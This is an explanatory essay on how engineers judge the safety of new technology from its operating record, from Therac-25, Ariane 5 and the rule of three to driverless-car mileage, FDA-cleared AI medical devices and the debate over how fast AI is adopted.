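The software therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. A tester could easily press the button hundreds of times without seeing this happen.

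After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the typing fault in a Therac-20 as well. Whenever a new class of students began using the machine, they edited the settings in odd ways and its fuses kept blowing. People had treated the blown fuses as a nuisance, but they were the only evidence of a deadly fault in the older machine's service history.

AECL's safety analysis had left out software errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a switch and changed it. It claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

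Sources differ on how many people the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine harmed. Leveson's 2017 article counts six people overdosed between June 1985 and January 1987, while her older essay on steam, as reprinted by IEEE PSES, gives seven accidents and four deaths. Six is the better figure, because the 1993 investigation identified six patients individually and no identified patient corresponds to the seventh accident. Three of the six died of their overdoses, two treated in Tyler and one in Yakima. The Hamilton patient had severe radiation injuries but died of cancer, and the count of four deaths probably includes her.

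In 1987 AECL finally added hardware that could shut off the beam without relying on the software. Leveson concludes more broadly that software can be safe only in a particular machine, and that government standards are wrong to treat reused software as safer. She also distrusts calculated probabilities and prefers the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before SUBSAFE began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme covered. Submarines improved in other ways over those decades, so SUBSAFE may not explain the whole decline in losses.

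### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Its navigation units, which measured its position and motion, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, a successful rocket that had been flying since 1988. About 37 seconds into the flight, both units shut down.

The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to one conversion. The software took a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it as a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected to save computing time, because on Ariane 4 the number could never get that large. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. If the number peaked at 10,000 during this stage of an Ariane 4 launch, it would reach

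5 × 10,000 = 50,000

on Ariane 5, which does not fit. The actual values were different, but the mechanism was the same.

The back-up unit could not take over because it ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent out a diagnostic message, which the flight computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct an error that did not exist, and the rocket began to break up and then destroyed itself. Nobody was hurt, but four scientific satellites were lost, at a cost usually put at about $370 million.

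The calculation that failed helped align the navigation unit before launch and was not needed in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after lift-off so that a late hold in the countdown would not force a long restart. Ariane 5 had no use for this. The inquiry recommended switching the function off at lift-off and testing the navigation units against Ariane 5's flight path, which would have exposed the fault on the ground. Nobody had done so, partly because the units had worked well on Ariane 4.

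### Too little experience or the wrong experience

These four cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot give a failure rate. The Kalman filter was used on a flight around the Moon after eight years, and fuzzy control ran Sendai's trains after seven, both without a comparable disaster. Four failures would be an alarming share of 10 technologies with equally short or unsuitable records but a small share of 500, and nobody has counted how many there have been.

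The cases are more useful for telling apart two problems that call for different remedies.

| Case | Experience beforehand | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure steam | About a century at low pressure | The stresses of high pressure, and poorly trained operators |
| X-15 controller | At most 13 hours on the X-15, plus tests on fighters | Most combinations of faults |
| X-15 wingtip probe | Flights at lower altitude | Thin air |
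| Therac-25 | Years of use of the Therac-20 | Operation without hardware interlocks |
| Ariane 5 | Eight years of Ariane 4 flights | Higher horizontal speed |

The X-15's controller had too little experience. More flights, preferably without a person aboard, would probably have shown more of what it did at high gain when other equipment failed. But no number of Ariane 4 launches could have exposed the fault that destroyed Ariane 5, because Ariane 4 never reached the horizontal speed that triggered it. A longer record would only have made the engineers more confident. The engineers needed a list of the ways the new rocket differed from the old one, and a test of the software under each of them.

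The Therac-20 is an awkward case because its record did contain signs of the fault. Hospitals saw the fuses blow, but the machine was safe, so nobody had much reason to ask why. Before engineers remove a backup, they need to know how often it has had to act, and they cannot learn that from a history that records only accidents.

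## How does a failure rate fall with experience, and how much experience is enough?

A system's failure rate usually falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In typical engineering data, ten times as much operating experience cuts the rate by about 60%, if engineers find and fix the cause of each failure. Proving that the rate has become very low is much harder. Engineers would need about three billion hours of failure-free operation to show by use alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours.

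### Duane's law

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane plotted the failure records of systems under development on logarithmic paper. According to NIST, the US institute for measurement standards, the points tended to fall on a straight line, and many engineers have since found the same with other systems. The line corresponds to

n(t) / t = k × t^(−α)

where n(t) is the number of failures in the first t hours, k depends on the system, and α measures how fast it improves. The left side is the cumulative failure rate. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, a NASA paper, gives 0.2 to 0.6 as the usual range for α.

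Suppose a new controller fails 100 times in its first 1,000 hours, a rate of 0.1 per hour. If α is 0.4, the cumulative rate after 10,000 hours is

0.1 × 10^(−0.4) = 0.04 per hour

which is 60% lower. That average still includes the bad early hours. By the formula in NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, the current rate is 1 − α times the cumulative one, so the controller now fails about 0.024 times per hour, or once in 42 hours. Another 60% cut will take until hour 100,000. Cutting the rate to a tenth takes 10^(1/0.4), or about 316 times the experience.

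Progress slows because testers find and fix the most frequent faults first. Suppose a program has one fault that appears every 10 hours and another that appears every 10,000. Testers will probably find the first within a day or two, and fixing it greatly lowers the failure rate. Finding the second may take more than a year of running, and fixing it lowers the rate only slightly. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

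They also give figures from tests of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. That corresponds to an α of about 0.53, near the top of the usual range.

Duane's law assumes that people report failures and fix their causes, and that operating conditions stay the same. Use alone doesn't lower the failure rate. The Therac-20 blew fuses for years, but nobody traced the cause, so its software got no safer. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large, much-repaired programs reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. The NASA paper warns that reliability growth usually stops at some point, which makes it risky to extend a Duane line far beyond the data.

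### Airliners by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations. "Fatal" accidents here include those with only serious injuries.

| Generation | First service | What was new | Ten years ending | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early automatic flight control | about 1981 | 2.45 |
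| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | about 2008 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 2025 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire that keeps the aircraft within safe limits | 2025 | 0.04 |

The rate fell about 60-fold from the first generation to the fourth. With an α of 0.4, a fall that large would take nearly 30,000 times as much experience, and airlines' total experience grew far less than that. So the fall can't have come mainly from fixing faults one by one in existing designs. Manufacturers also replaced the designs, using what they had learned from accidents.

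The types of accident that declined support this. Crashes into terrain were 87% less frequent in generation 3, which introduced terrain warnings, than in generation 2. Loss-of-control accidents were 91% less frequent in generation 4, which introduced fly-by-wire, than in generation 3. But Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture, all of which improved over the same decades. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4's flights in 2025.

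The fairest comparison is between generations 3 and 4 over the last ten years, when both flew in the same airspace under similar rules. Generation 4's rate was still less than a third of generation 3's, though some of that gap may reflect differences in how airlines use older aircraft. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft, two of them freighters. Airbus excluded the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people that June because investigators had not yet established its cause. Including it would raise the 2025 rate for all jets from 0.09 to 0.11 per million flights.

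These figures leave out each generation's first years, because Airbus starts each curve in the tenth year of service. The yearly rate for all jets was highest in the 1960s, when jets were new and flights were few. The Airbus A320, the first generation 4 jet, had two fatal crashes on scheduled passenger flights in its first four years of service, in India in 1990 and in France in January 1992, not counting an air-show crash in 1988. At generation 4's recent rate, two fatal accidents would be expected in about 50 million flights. The whole A320 family had made just over 62 million flights by the time of *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Two crashes are too few for a good estimate, but the early rate was almost certainly many times the recent one.

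### Bridges that stretched a proven design

A good record can also lead to failure if it encourages engineers to take a design further than anyone has tested it, as has happened with bridges. In 1977 the British engineer Paul Sibly wrote a doctoral thesis on structures that failed because someone had extended an existing design to a new situation. According to the engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist, Sibly studied four types of large metal bridge, each of which ended in a dramatic collapse.

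Over several decades, engineers made the decks of suspension bridges shallower and lighter in proportion to their length, and the bridges stood. The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was only 1/350 as deep as its main span was long. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a moderate wind twisted it apart. Wind had hardly affected the stiffer decks of earlier bridges, so engineers had learned little about the danger from those bridges' success.

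An airliner fleet produces many small failures that engineers can learn from before a disaster, but a standing bridge shows little sign of how close it is to falling. The next bridge is also usually a different size, so the assumption of constant conditions fails with each more ambitious design.

Sibly and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, also noticed that the collapses came roughly 30 years apart. According to Discover magazine, Petroski's explanation is that a new generation of engineers takes about that long to arrive and forget the old lessons. Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, asks whether the interval is just a coincidence, and it may well be. The last collapse in the series was in 1970, so the next was due in 2000. In a 2006 article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction, Petroski pointed to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000 but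 did not collapse. Discover suggested instead that the collapse came seven years late. The pattern is hard to disprove if either event can count as fitting it.

Stretched designs are the stronger explanation. The Millennium Bridge had an unusually shallow profile, and its designers had assumed that pedestrians push down on a footbridge but not sideways. The sideways push dominated the bridge's response.

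### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT)

If λT is 3, this is about 0.05. A system with a failure rate above 3/T would therefore have less than a 5% chance of running for T hours without a failure. When a system does run that long without one, statisticians say they are 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/T. This is the rule of three, which gave the limits quoted earlier for the RAF's automatic landings and the first automatic insulin pump.

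For aviation's target of one in a billion per hour, the rule requires

3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

or about 342,000 years on one unit. A thousand airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years. If the A320 family's 62 million flights lasted two hours on average, they add up to 124 million hours. Even if a particular catastrophic failure had never happened in all that time, the record would only show that its rate was below about one in 41 million hours, which is 24 times weaker than the target.

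Littlewood and Strigini come to a similar conclusion by Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For somebody who starts with no opinion about a program, the chance that it will run for another t hours after T clean ones is

T / (T + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only one chance in a million of lasting another billion. A developer's good record adds little confidence. If all ten earlier projects met their targets, an observer who started with no opinion should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing.

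The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the same case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

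They also checked whether debugging could shorten the wait. In one experiment, removing the first six bugs from a program cut its chance of failing on a given input from almost certain to less than 1 in 1,000. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed. But the last of them would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

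Testing is much more practical for systems that act rarely. If a system handles one input a day and a computer can test each in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's testing time falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, so testing can't save time by skipping idle periods between them. Nuclear shutdown systems are easier to test because they act rarely. Thomas notes that the main computer protection system at Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence.

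Another possible shortcut is to use separately written versions of a program, as Airbus did in the A320. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one to a modest standard and multiply their failure probabilities. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than would be expected if they did. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal the problem.

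Cheaper computing has since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that this helps, but say it shifts the doubt to the simulator and to the program that checks each answer. They also deny ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove. The amount of evidence that can be gathered differs greatly between a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system and a nationwide air traffic system.

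### How many miles should a driverless car drive?

The best-known use of the rule of three is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, it would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that such cars are safe enough before people start using them.

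A common objection is that the calculation ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds what a developer might already know. Suppose the developer aims to make the car 100 times safer than a human driver and is 90% confident of having succeeded, perhaps because a simple, well-checked safety system can stop the car. The method then makes the least favourable assumption that fits this belief, which is that if the car has missed its goal, it is only just worse than a human driver, so the problem is hard to detect.

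The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, because an unsafe car would be a little less likely to manage it. After n miles they have grown by a factor of e^(dn), where d is the difference between the two death rates, about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. So

n = ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) = 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's figure. If the developer is only 10% confident at the start, the same calculation gives 476 million miles. The method is also much stricter than the classical calculation once people have died. With 43 deaths on record, showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles under the classical calculation. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, it takes 79 billion, even for a developer who started out 90% confident.

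The answer therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. That figure has to come from design reviews, simulation or the record of similar systems, and an overconfident developer will get an answer that is too low. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list reply to a critic who called RAND's assumptions simplistic, Strigini (2025) agrees that cars and roads change in practice. Strigini still finds RAND's calculation useful, because a safety claim that fails even under ideal assumptions must be too optimistic.

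### Credit for service history

Some safety standards allow a "proven in use" argument, in which a manufacturer uses a good service history in place of part of the usual evidence. An annex to IEC 61508, which defines the SILs, applies the rule of three to systems that work continuously. At 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs 300,000 hours of operation without a failure for SIL 1, 3 million for SIL 2, 30 million for SIL 3 and 300 million for SIL 4.

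ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, requires about 1.2 billion hours without a dangerous incident for its strictest grade, but at only 70% confidence. A million cars driven for an hour a day would reach this total in a little over three years. Carmakers can therefore collect far more evidence than aircraft makers, but only for parts already in a very large number of cars.

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lets an applicant offer service experience as an alternative way of meeting some requirements, but does not set a number of hours. The applicant has to show that the old and new uses are similar, that operators reported problems reliably and that software changes were controlled. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the previous version, DO-178B, for demanding a very low probability of failure and then certifying software by methods that could not demonstrate it. Some engineers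 replied that nobody can demonstrate such a low probability, so the standard was right not to require this. Littlewood and Strigini answered that without probabilities there is no good way to settle whose methods lead to fewer accidents. Regulators already knew of the problem, and *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the A320's software.

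Thomas gives three conditions for using a clean record this way. Future inputs must be like past ones, someone must have detected and recorded every dangerous failure, and the software must not have changed. He thinks most arguments for reusing software in safety-critical systems meet none of them.

A record that lists every failure can still be misleading if it doesn't distinguish between types of failure. For example, a car's safety monitor can brake for no reason or miss a real danger, and a log may record both simply as "failure". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such a log can make a system look much safer than the evidence justifies, even when an assessor tries to interpret it cautiously.

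The ban on changes is the hardest condition to meet, because a failure rate falls only when engineers change something. If a programmer alters one line of a program that has run for 10 million hours without trouble, the new line has no operating history and could contain a fault that appears on the first day. Thomas would therefore discard all the earlier evidence unless the developer can prove that the change does not affect the failure rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts testing as evidence of reliability only for the version tested.

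Discarding the whole record seems too strict for a small change, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old record might still count. Suppose a developer updates a car's software after the 69 million miles in their earlier example. If the developer is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. The requirement is higher because the old version started with 90% confidence that it had met its own safety goal, while the new version has only a weaker assurance that it is probably no worse than the old one.

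Evidence also loses value when the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor in the example is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure are worth only about 120 summer ones.

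Nobody can collect a lifetime's evidence in advance, but regulators can ask for enough to cover a short period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* describes how this could work for a new airliner. Test flights and design checks need only give confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months go well, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. Each new period is short enough for the existing record to support a useful prediction about it. The method limits how many people are exposed to a hidden fault, but passengers in the first six months still face more uncertainty than those who fly later, and a major software update would bring back some of that uncertainty.

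## Is machine learning skipping the maturing period?

Machine learning reached cars and clinics within about six years of its first commercial successes, while the nine industrial cases compared earlier took a median of 33 years to reach their new roles. In airliner flight control, neural networks are still not in use after more than 30 years, and the rules for certifying them are still being written. Most of the quick adoptions are in roles where a person can catch a mistake, and regulators approved only some of those uses.

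### Neural networks in banks and laboratories

A neural network calculates its answer from adjustable numbers called weights. Take a tiny network that looks for abnormal cells, using the size and darkness of the nucleus on scales from 0 to 1:

score = 2 × size + 1 × darkness − 2

A cell with size 0.9 and darkness 0.6 scores 0.4, and any positive score means "suspicious". If an expert has labelled that cell healthy, the training program lowers the weights slightly and moves on to the next example. Real networks have thousands or billions of weights. No engineer chooses them, and the rule they produce together is hard to state.

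Banks were early customers for neural networks. Card issuers began using them to spot fraudulent payments in about 1992, and in 1996 the cash-machine maker NCR began selling a cheque reader based on networks from Bell Labs. A misread cheque cost money, but the system passed doubtful cheques to a person.

In 1995 the FDA approved PAPNET, which used a neural network to recheck cervical smears for signs of cancer. This was three years after neural networks were used for fraud detection and one year before they were used for cheque reading. A smear can contain a few abnormal cells among hundreds of thousands of normal ones, and tired laboratory staff miss some. PAPNET took slides that a person had already judged normal, picked out the 128 most suspicious images on each and showed them to a specialist. Its maker went bankrupt in 1999, so PAPNET had a short service history.

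### Deep networks

Deep networks process data in many layers, which lets them work directly from raw images or sound. They became prominent in 2012, when one won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google began using deep networks for speech recognition on phones the same year, so 2012 can also serve as the date of their first large-scale commercial use.

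By October 2015 Tesla was selling a driver-assistance system that relied on a camera chip from the Israeli firm Mobileye. The chip used deep networks to interpret images of the road. The driver was supposed to keep watching and take over when necessary. As with anti-lock brakes, American law did not require an official to examine the system before sale.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first device allowed to give such a result without a doctor interpreting the image. A nurse takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. A missed case can lead to loss of sight, but the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next test to catch it. The makers had also tested the device on 900 patients.

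In October 2020, eight years after the image contest, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened taxi rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix. The 2015 systems had been acceptable because they still had a driver.

### What 1,614 devices amount to

The FDA keeps a list of authorised medical devices that use AI. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 in September 2026. Only 43 of them were authorised in the first 21 years, 1995 to 2015, while 335 were authorised in 2025. Another 181 were authorised in 2026, but this covers only half the year because the latest decision on the list is from 29 June (IntuitionLabs, 2026). The FDA also warns that the list is incomplete.

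Machines are taking over dangerous decisions less than this growth suggests. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices (76%), and a radiologist normally looks at the same images. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route.

Another 1,553, or 96%, used a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Mesko, this doesn't require new clinical trials. It gives a new device some credit for an older one's record, which is reasonable if the two really are alike. But the older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. If each new device handled 10% more kinds of image than its predecessor, the fifth successor would handle

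1.1⁵ = 1.6

times as many as the original, although no single step looked large. Engineers made the decks of suspension bridges thinner in much the same way.

Similarity is also harder to judge for machine learning than for a PID controller. Two PID controllers with the same three settings respond identically, so experience with one largely applies to the other. Two networks with the same design behave differently when trained on different images. A network's service history is therefore mostly evidence about that trained network rather than about the method.

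### Language models in the surgery

A large language model learns from text and can answer questions and carry out other written tasks. OpenAI had been selling businesses access to one since 2020, but most people first came across the technology when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

By January 2025, a quarter of British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in a survey of about 1,000 were using such tools in clinical practice. Ninety-five percent reported no formal training, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). A larger survey followed that summer. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* gives results for 2,108 GPs, of whom 28% used AI of some kind:

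| Source of the tools | Share of all GPs |
|---|---|
| The practice only | 13% |
| The GP only | 11% |
| Both | 4% |

So 15% of GPs were using at least some tools that they had found for themselves. Most users wanted help with notes and paperwork. Only 28% of them used AI for clinical decisions, which comes to

0.28 × 0.28 = 8%

of all the GPs in the survey. That is a small minority, but it took less than three years from ChatGPT's release. Note-taking is not free of risk either. If an AI tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's notes, the next doctor may prescribe penicillin.

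American doctors report much more use. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) puts the share using AI at 81% in early 2026, up from 38% in 2023. TechTarget (2026) gives 72% for what appears to be the same survey, with a different number of respondents. Either figure is about double the 2023 share. Both cover every kind of AI, and the most common uses were summarising research and writing documentation.

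Hardly any of this needed a regulator's permission. MedTech Dive reports that general chatbots fall outside the FDA's remit, and that many firms build administrative tools that avoid the rules for medical devices. A doctor who types a treatment plan into a chatbot is using a general product for a medical purpose, and needs only a web browser to do it. By contrast, a plant engineer who wanted to use a PLC for emergency shutdown had to buy it, wire it in and get colleagues to agree.

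### Has the FDA cleared a language model?

A US government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any device using generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images. Mesko writes the same. But the FDA cleared a product called UpDoc in December 2025, and its maker says its technology uses language models that talk to patients.

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The consultancy behind Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) pieced together how it probably works from the FDA's summary and the company's patents:

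1. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text.
2. A language model turns the patient's words into entries in fixed fields.
3. A separate program calculates the dose from rules and limits that a clinician has set.
4. The language model tells the patient the result, or the system refers the case to a clinician.

Innolitics could not confirm that the company's June 2026 announcement was about the version cleared in December, and the FDA names no language model in its public record. If it was the same version, the announcement and the record may differ only because the FDA classes UpDoc as a dose calculator. The FDA compared UpDoc with an older insulin calculator and cleared it without requiring clinical testing, although a Stanford trial had tested a voice-based system for adjusting insulin.

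The design resembles Sendai's, where fuzzy rules drove the train and a separate system enforced the speed limits. Here the fixed rules prevent the language model from inventing a dose, but not from misinterpreting what the patient says. Suppose a patient reports a morning reading of 6.4 mmol/l and the model records 16.4. If the clinician's rule is to add 2 units of insulin whenever the reading is above 7, the program will follow the rule and raise the dose. A simple range check won't catch the error because 16.4 is a plausible reading, just as 50 degrees was for the stuck thermometer.

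### A maturing period with patients in it

The FDA has also started a pilot, TEMPO, in which it does not enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while some manufacturers collect data from real use. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) names the first participant, a glucose-monitoring programme from Dexcom, and states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices work for the uses in question.

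Another participant, Limbic, provides talking therapy by phone, using an AI voice. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* calls it the first generative device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge under such a pilot.

TEMPO is arguably a maturing period, since it limits the products and purposes and requires someone to collect the results. But earlier technologies matured in refineries, whereas TEMPO's devices mature while patients are using them. Poor dietary advice is unlikely to kill anyone, but a therapy program might if it misses a caller's suicidal intentions.

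Rules for generative devices in general are at an early stage. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, which is neither a rule nor draft guidance. It proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Under that test, a program that explains a blood result would be rated far less risky than one that changes an insulin dose on its own.

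The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy may be months or years away. The law firm points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the main guidance only years later. In the meantime the agency set policy by approving individual products, as Britain's regulators had done with automatic landing. The FDA had received hundreds of comments on the new paper by November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

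The European Union has postponed its AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, they take effect in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into products that other safety laws already cover. Existing laws on medical devices and cars still apply.

### The lags side by side

| Technology | Starting point | Role | Lag (years) | Fallback |
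|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early neural networks | card fraud, about 1992 | rechecking cervical smears, 1995 | 3 | laboratory staff |
| Deep networks | commercial speech recognition, 2012 | driver assistance, 2015 | 3 | driver |
| Deep networks | same | eye-disease screening, 2018 | 6 | next eye test |
| Deep networks | same | taxis without drivers, 2020 | 8 | the car can stop |
| Large language models | public release, 2022 | GPs' clinical decisions, 2025 | under 3 | GP |
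| Large language models | same | insulin advice, 2025 | 3 | fixed dosing rules |

The GPs' use is uncertified, and the dates for cars are those of first sale or service. The language-model lags would be two years longer if counted from OpenAI's sales to businesses in 2020.

A bigger problem is that the table leaves out lags that haven't ended yet, which makes any recent technology look fast. The length of a lag also depends on the starting point. If deep networks are simply a later form of the neural networks that banks used in 1992, they took 28 years to reach driverless taxis, about as long as computers took to go from controlling a refinery to controlling the A320. Neither this count nor the shorter one is clearly right, because researchers worked on neural networks throughout those years, but using them to read cheques provided no experience with pedestrians.

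### Aviation is still counting

NASA flew a neural network as part of the flight controls of a modified F-15 in 1999, but aviation regulators still have not finished writing rules for learned components. Counted from 1992, the lag for airliner flight control is 34 years so far, with no end date.

One reason is that the software rules assume engineers wrote the software. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, engineers trace code to written requirements and test that the code meets them. In a network with 10 million weights that finds the runway in a camera image, no particular weight corresponds to a requirement like "recognise a runway in light snow". Engineers can instead show that the training images included enough snow, that the network did well on new images, and that something will detect conditions unlike those in training. Regulators have to decide how much of this evidence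 is enough.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, published its first formal proposal on AI in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. The FAA published a roadmap in 2024, but it sets no requirements. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, set up a joint committee to write a development standard for learned components. The first version of the standard covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service, which avoids the trouble the X-15 had with a controller that kept changing its own settings.

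The FAA intends to begin with low-risk uses and apply what it learns to riskier ones. Most earlier technologies did not have a planned maturing period like this. The plan also puts the standard before the technology, rather than after it as was usual. This order is slower, but it avoids having to regulate equipment that airlines already depend on.

### Cautious institutions and bold individuals

Two groups of writers disagree about whether such delays are typical. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and getting people to adopt those products. They say adoption lags decades behind in safety-critical areas.

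Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still use simple statistical formulas that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in new conditions. They cite a hospital sepsis tool that did far worse in use than in its maker's tests. They also note that a game-playing program can improve by playing itself for a few hours, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of improvement required driving on real roads while keeping the risk limited.

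The cars fit the history of control technology well. The 50 prediction tools are weaker evidence, because an old formula may survive when a newer method is only slightly better at predicting people's behaviour. Long delays also do not necessarily reflect caution, since in the earlier cases much of the delay passed before anybody tried the technology in its new field.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative users, while the boldest ones determine the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can consult a chatbot immediately. The group, which forecasts rapid AI progress, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It says the figure seems right to a team member who practises medicine in the San Francisco Bay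 Area.

The 76% figure is nearly ten times the 8% implied by the Nuffield Trust's survey. The countries differ, and the samples and questions may too, but 76% is a poor guide to doctors in general. The reply is still right about the mechanism, because many British GPs found their tools without their employer's help.

The two sides also measure use differently. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a bad measure of importance, since an official could set a tariff after a single session with a chatbot. In medicine, too, a one-minute question about a dose can matter more than a year of drafted letters.

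Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify what the AI is used for. A doctor can adopt a chatbot alone, but installing a neural network in flight controls isn't up to any one pilot. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, particularly where it needs robots or rebuilt factories. It disagrees more about the future, because it expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, after which past rates of adoption would be a poor guide.

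### The teenage driver

The AI Futures Project also doubts that learning to drive must be slow. Teenagers learn in a few months, some after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so a future AI that learns as efficiently might need no more practice.

This may be true of learning, but proving safety is a separate task. A car that had learned to drive in 20 hours would still need to drive RAND's 275 million miles without a death if test driving were the only evidence of its safety. Teenagers only have to pass a short test. Examiners can rely on it because millions of earlier teenagers have passed similar tests and gone on to drive, so insurers know roughly how often new drivers crash. New drivers crash more than experienced ones, and society accepts that. Earlier AI models can provide similar evidence about a new model only if its record resembles theirs.

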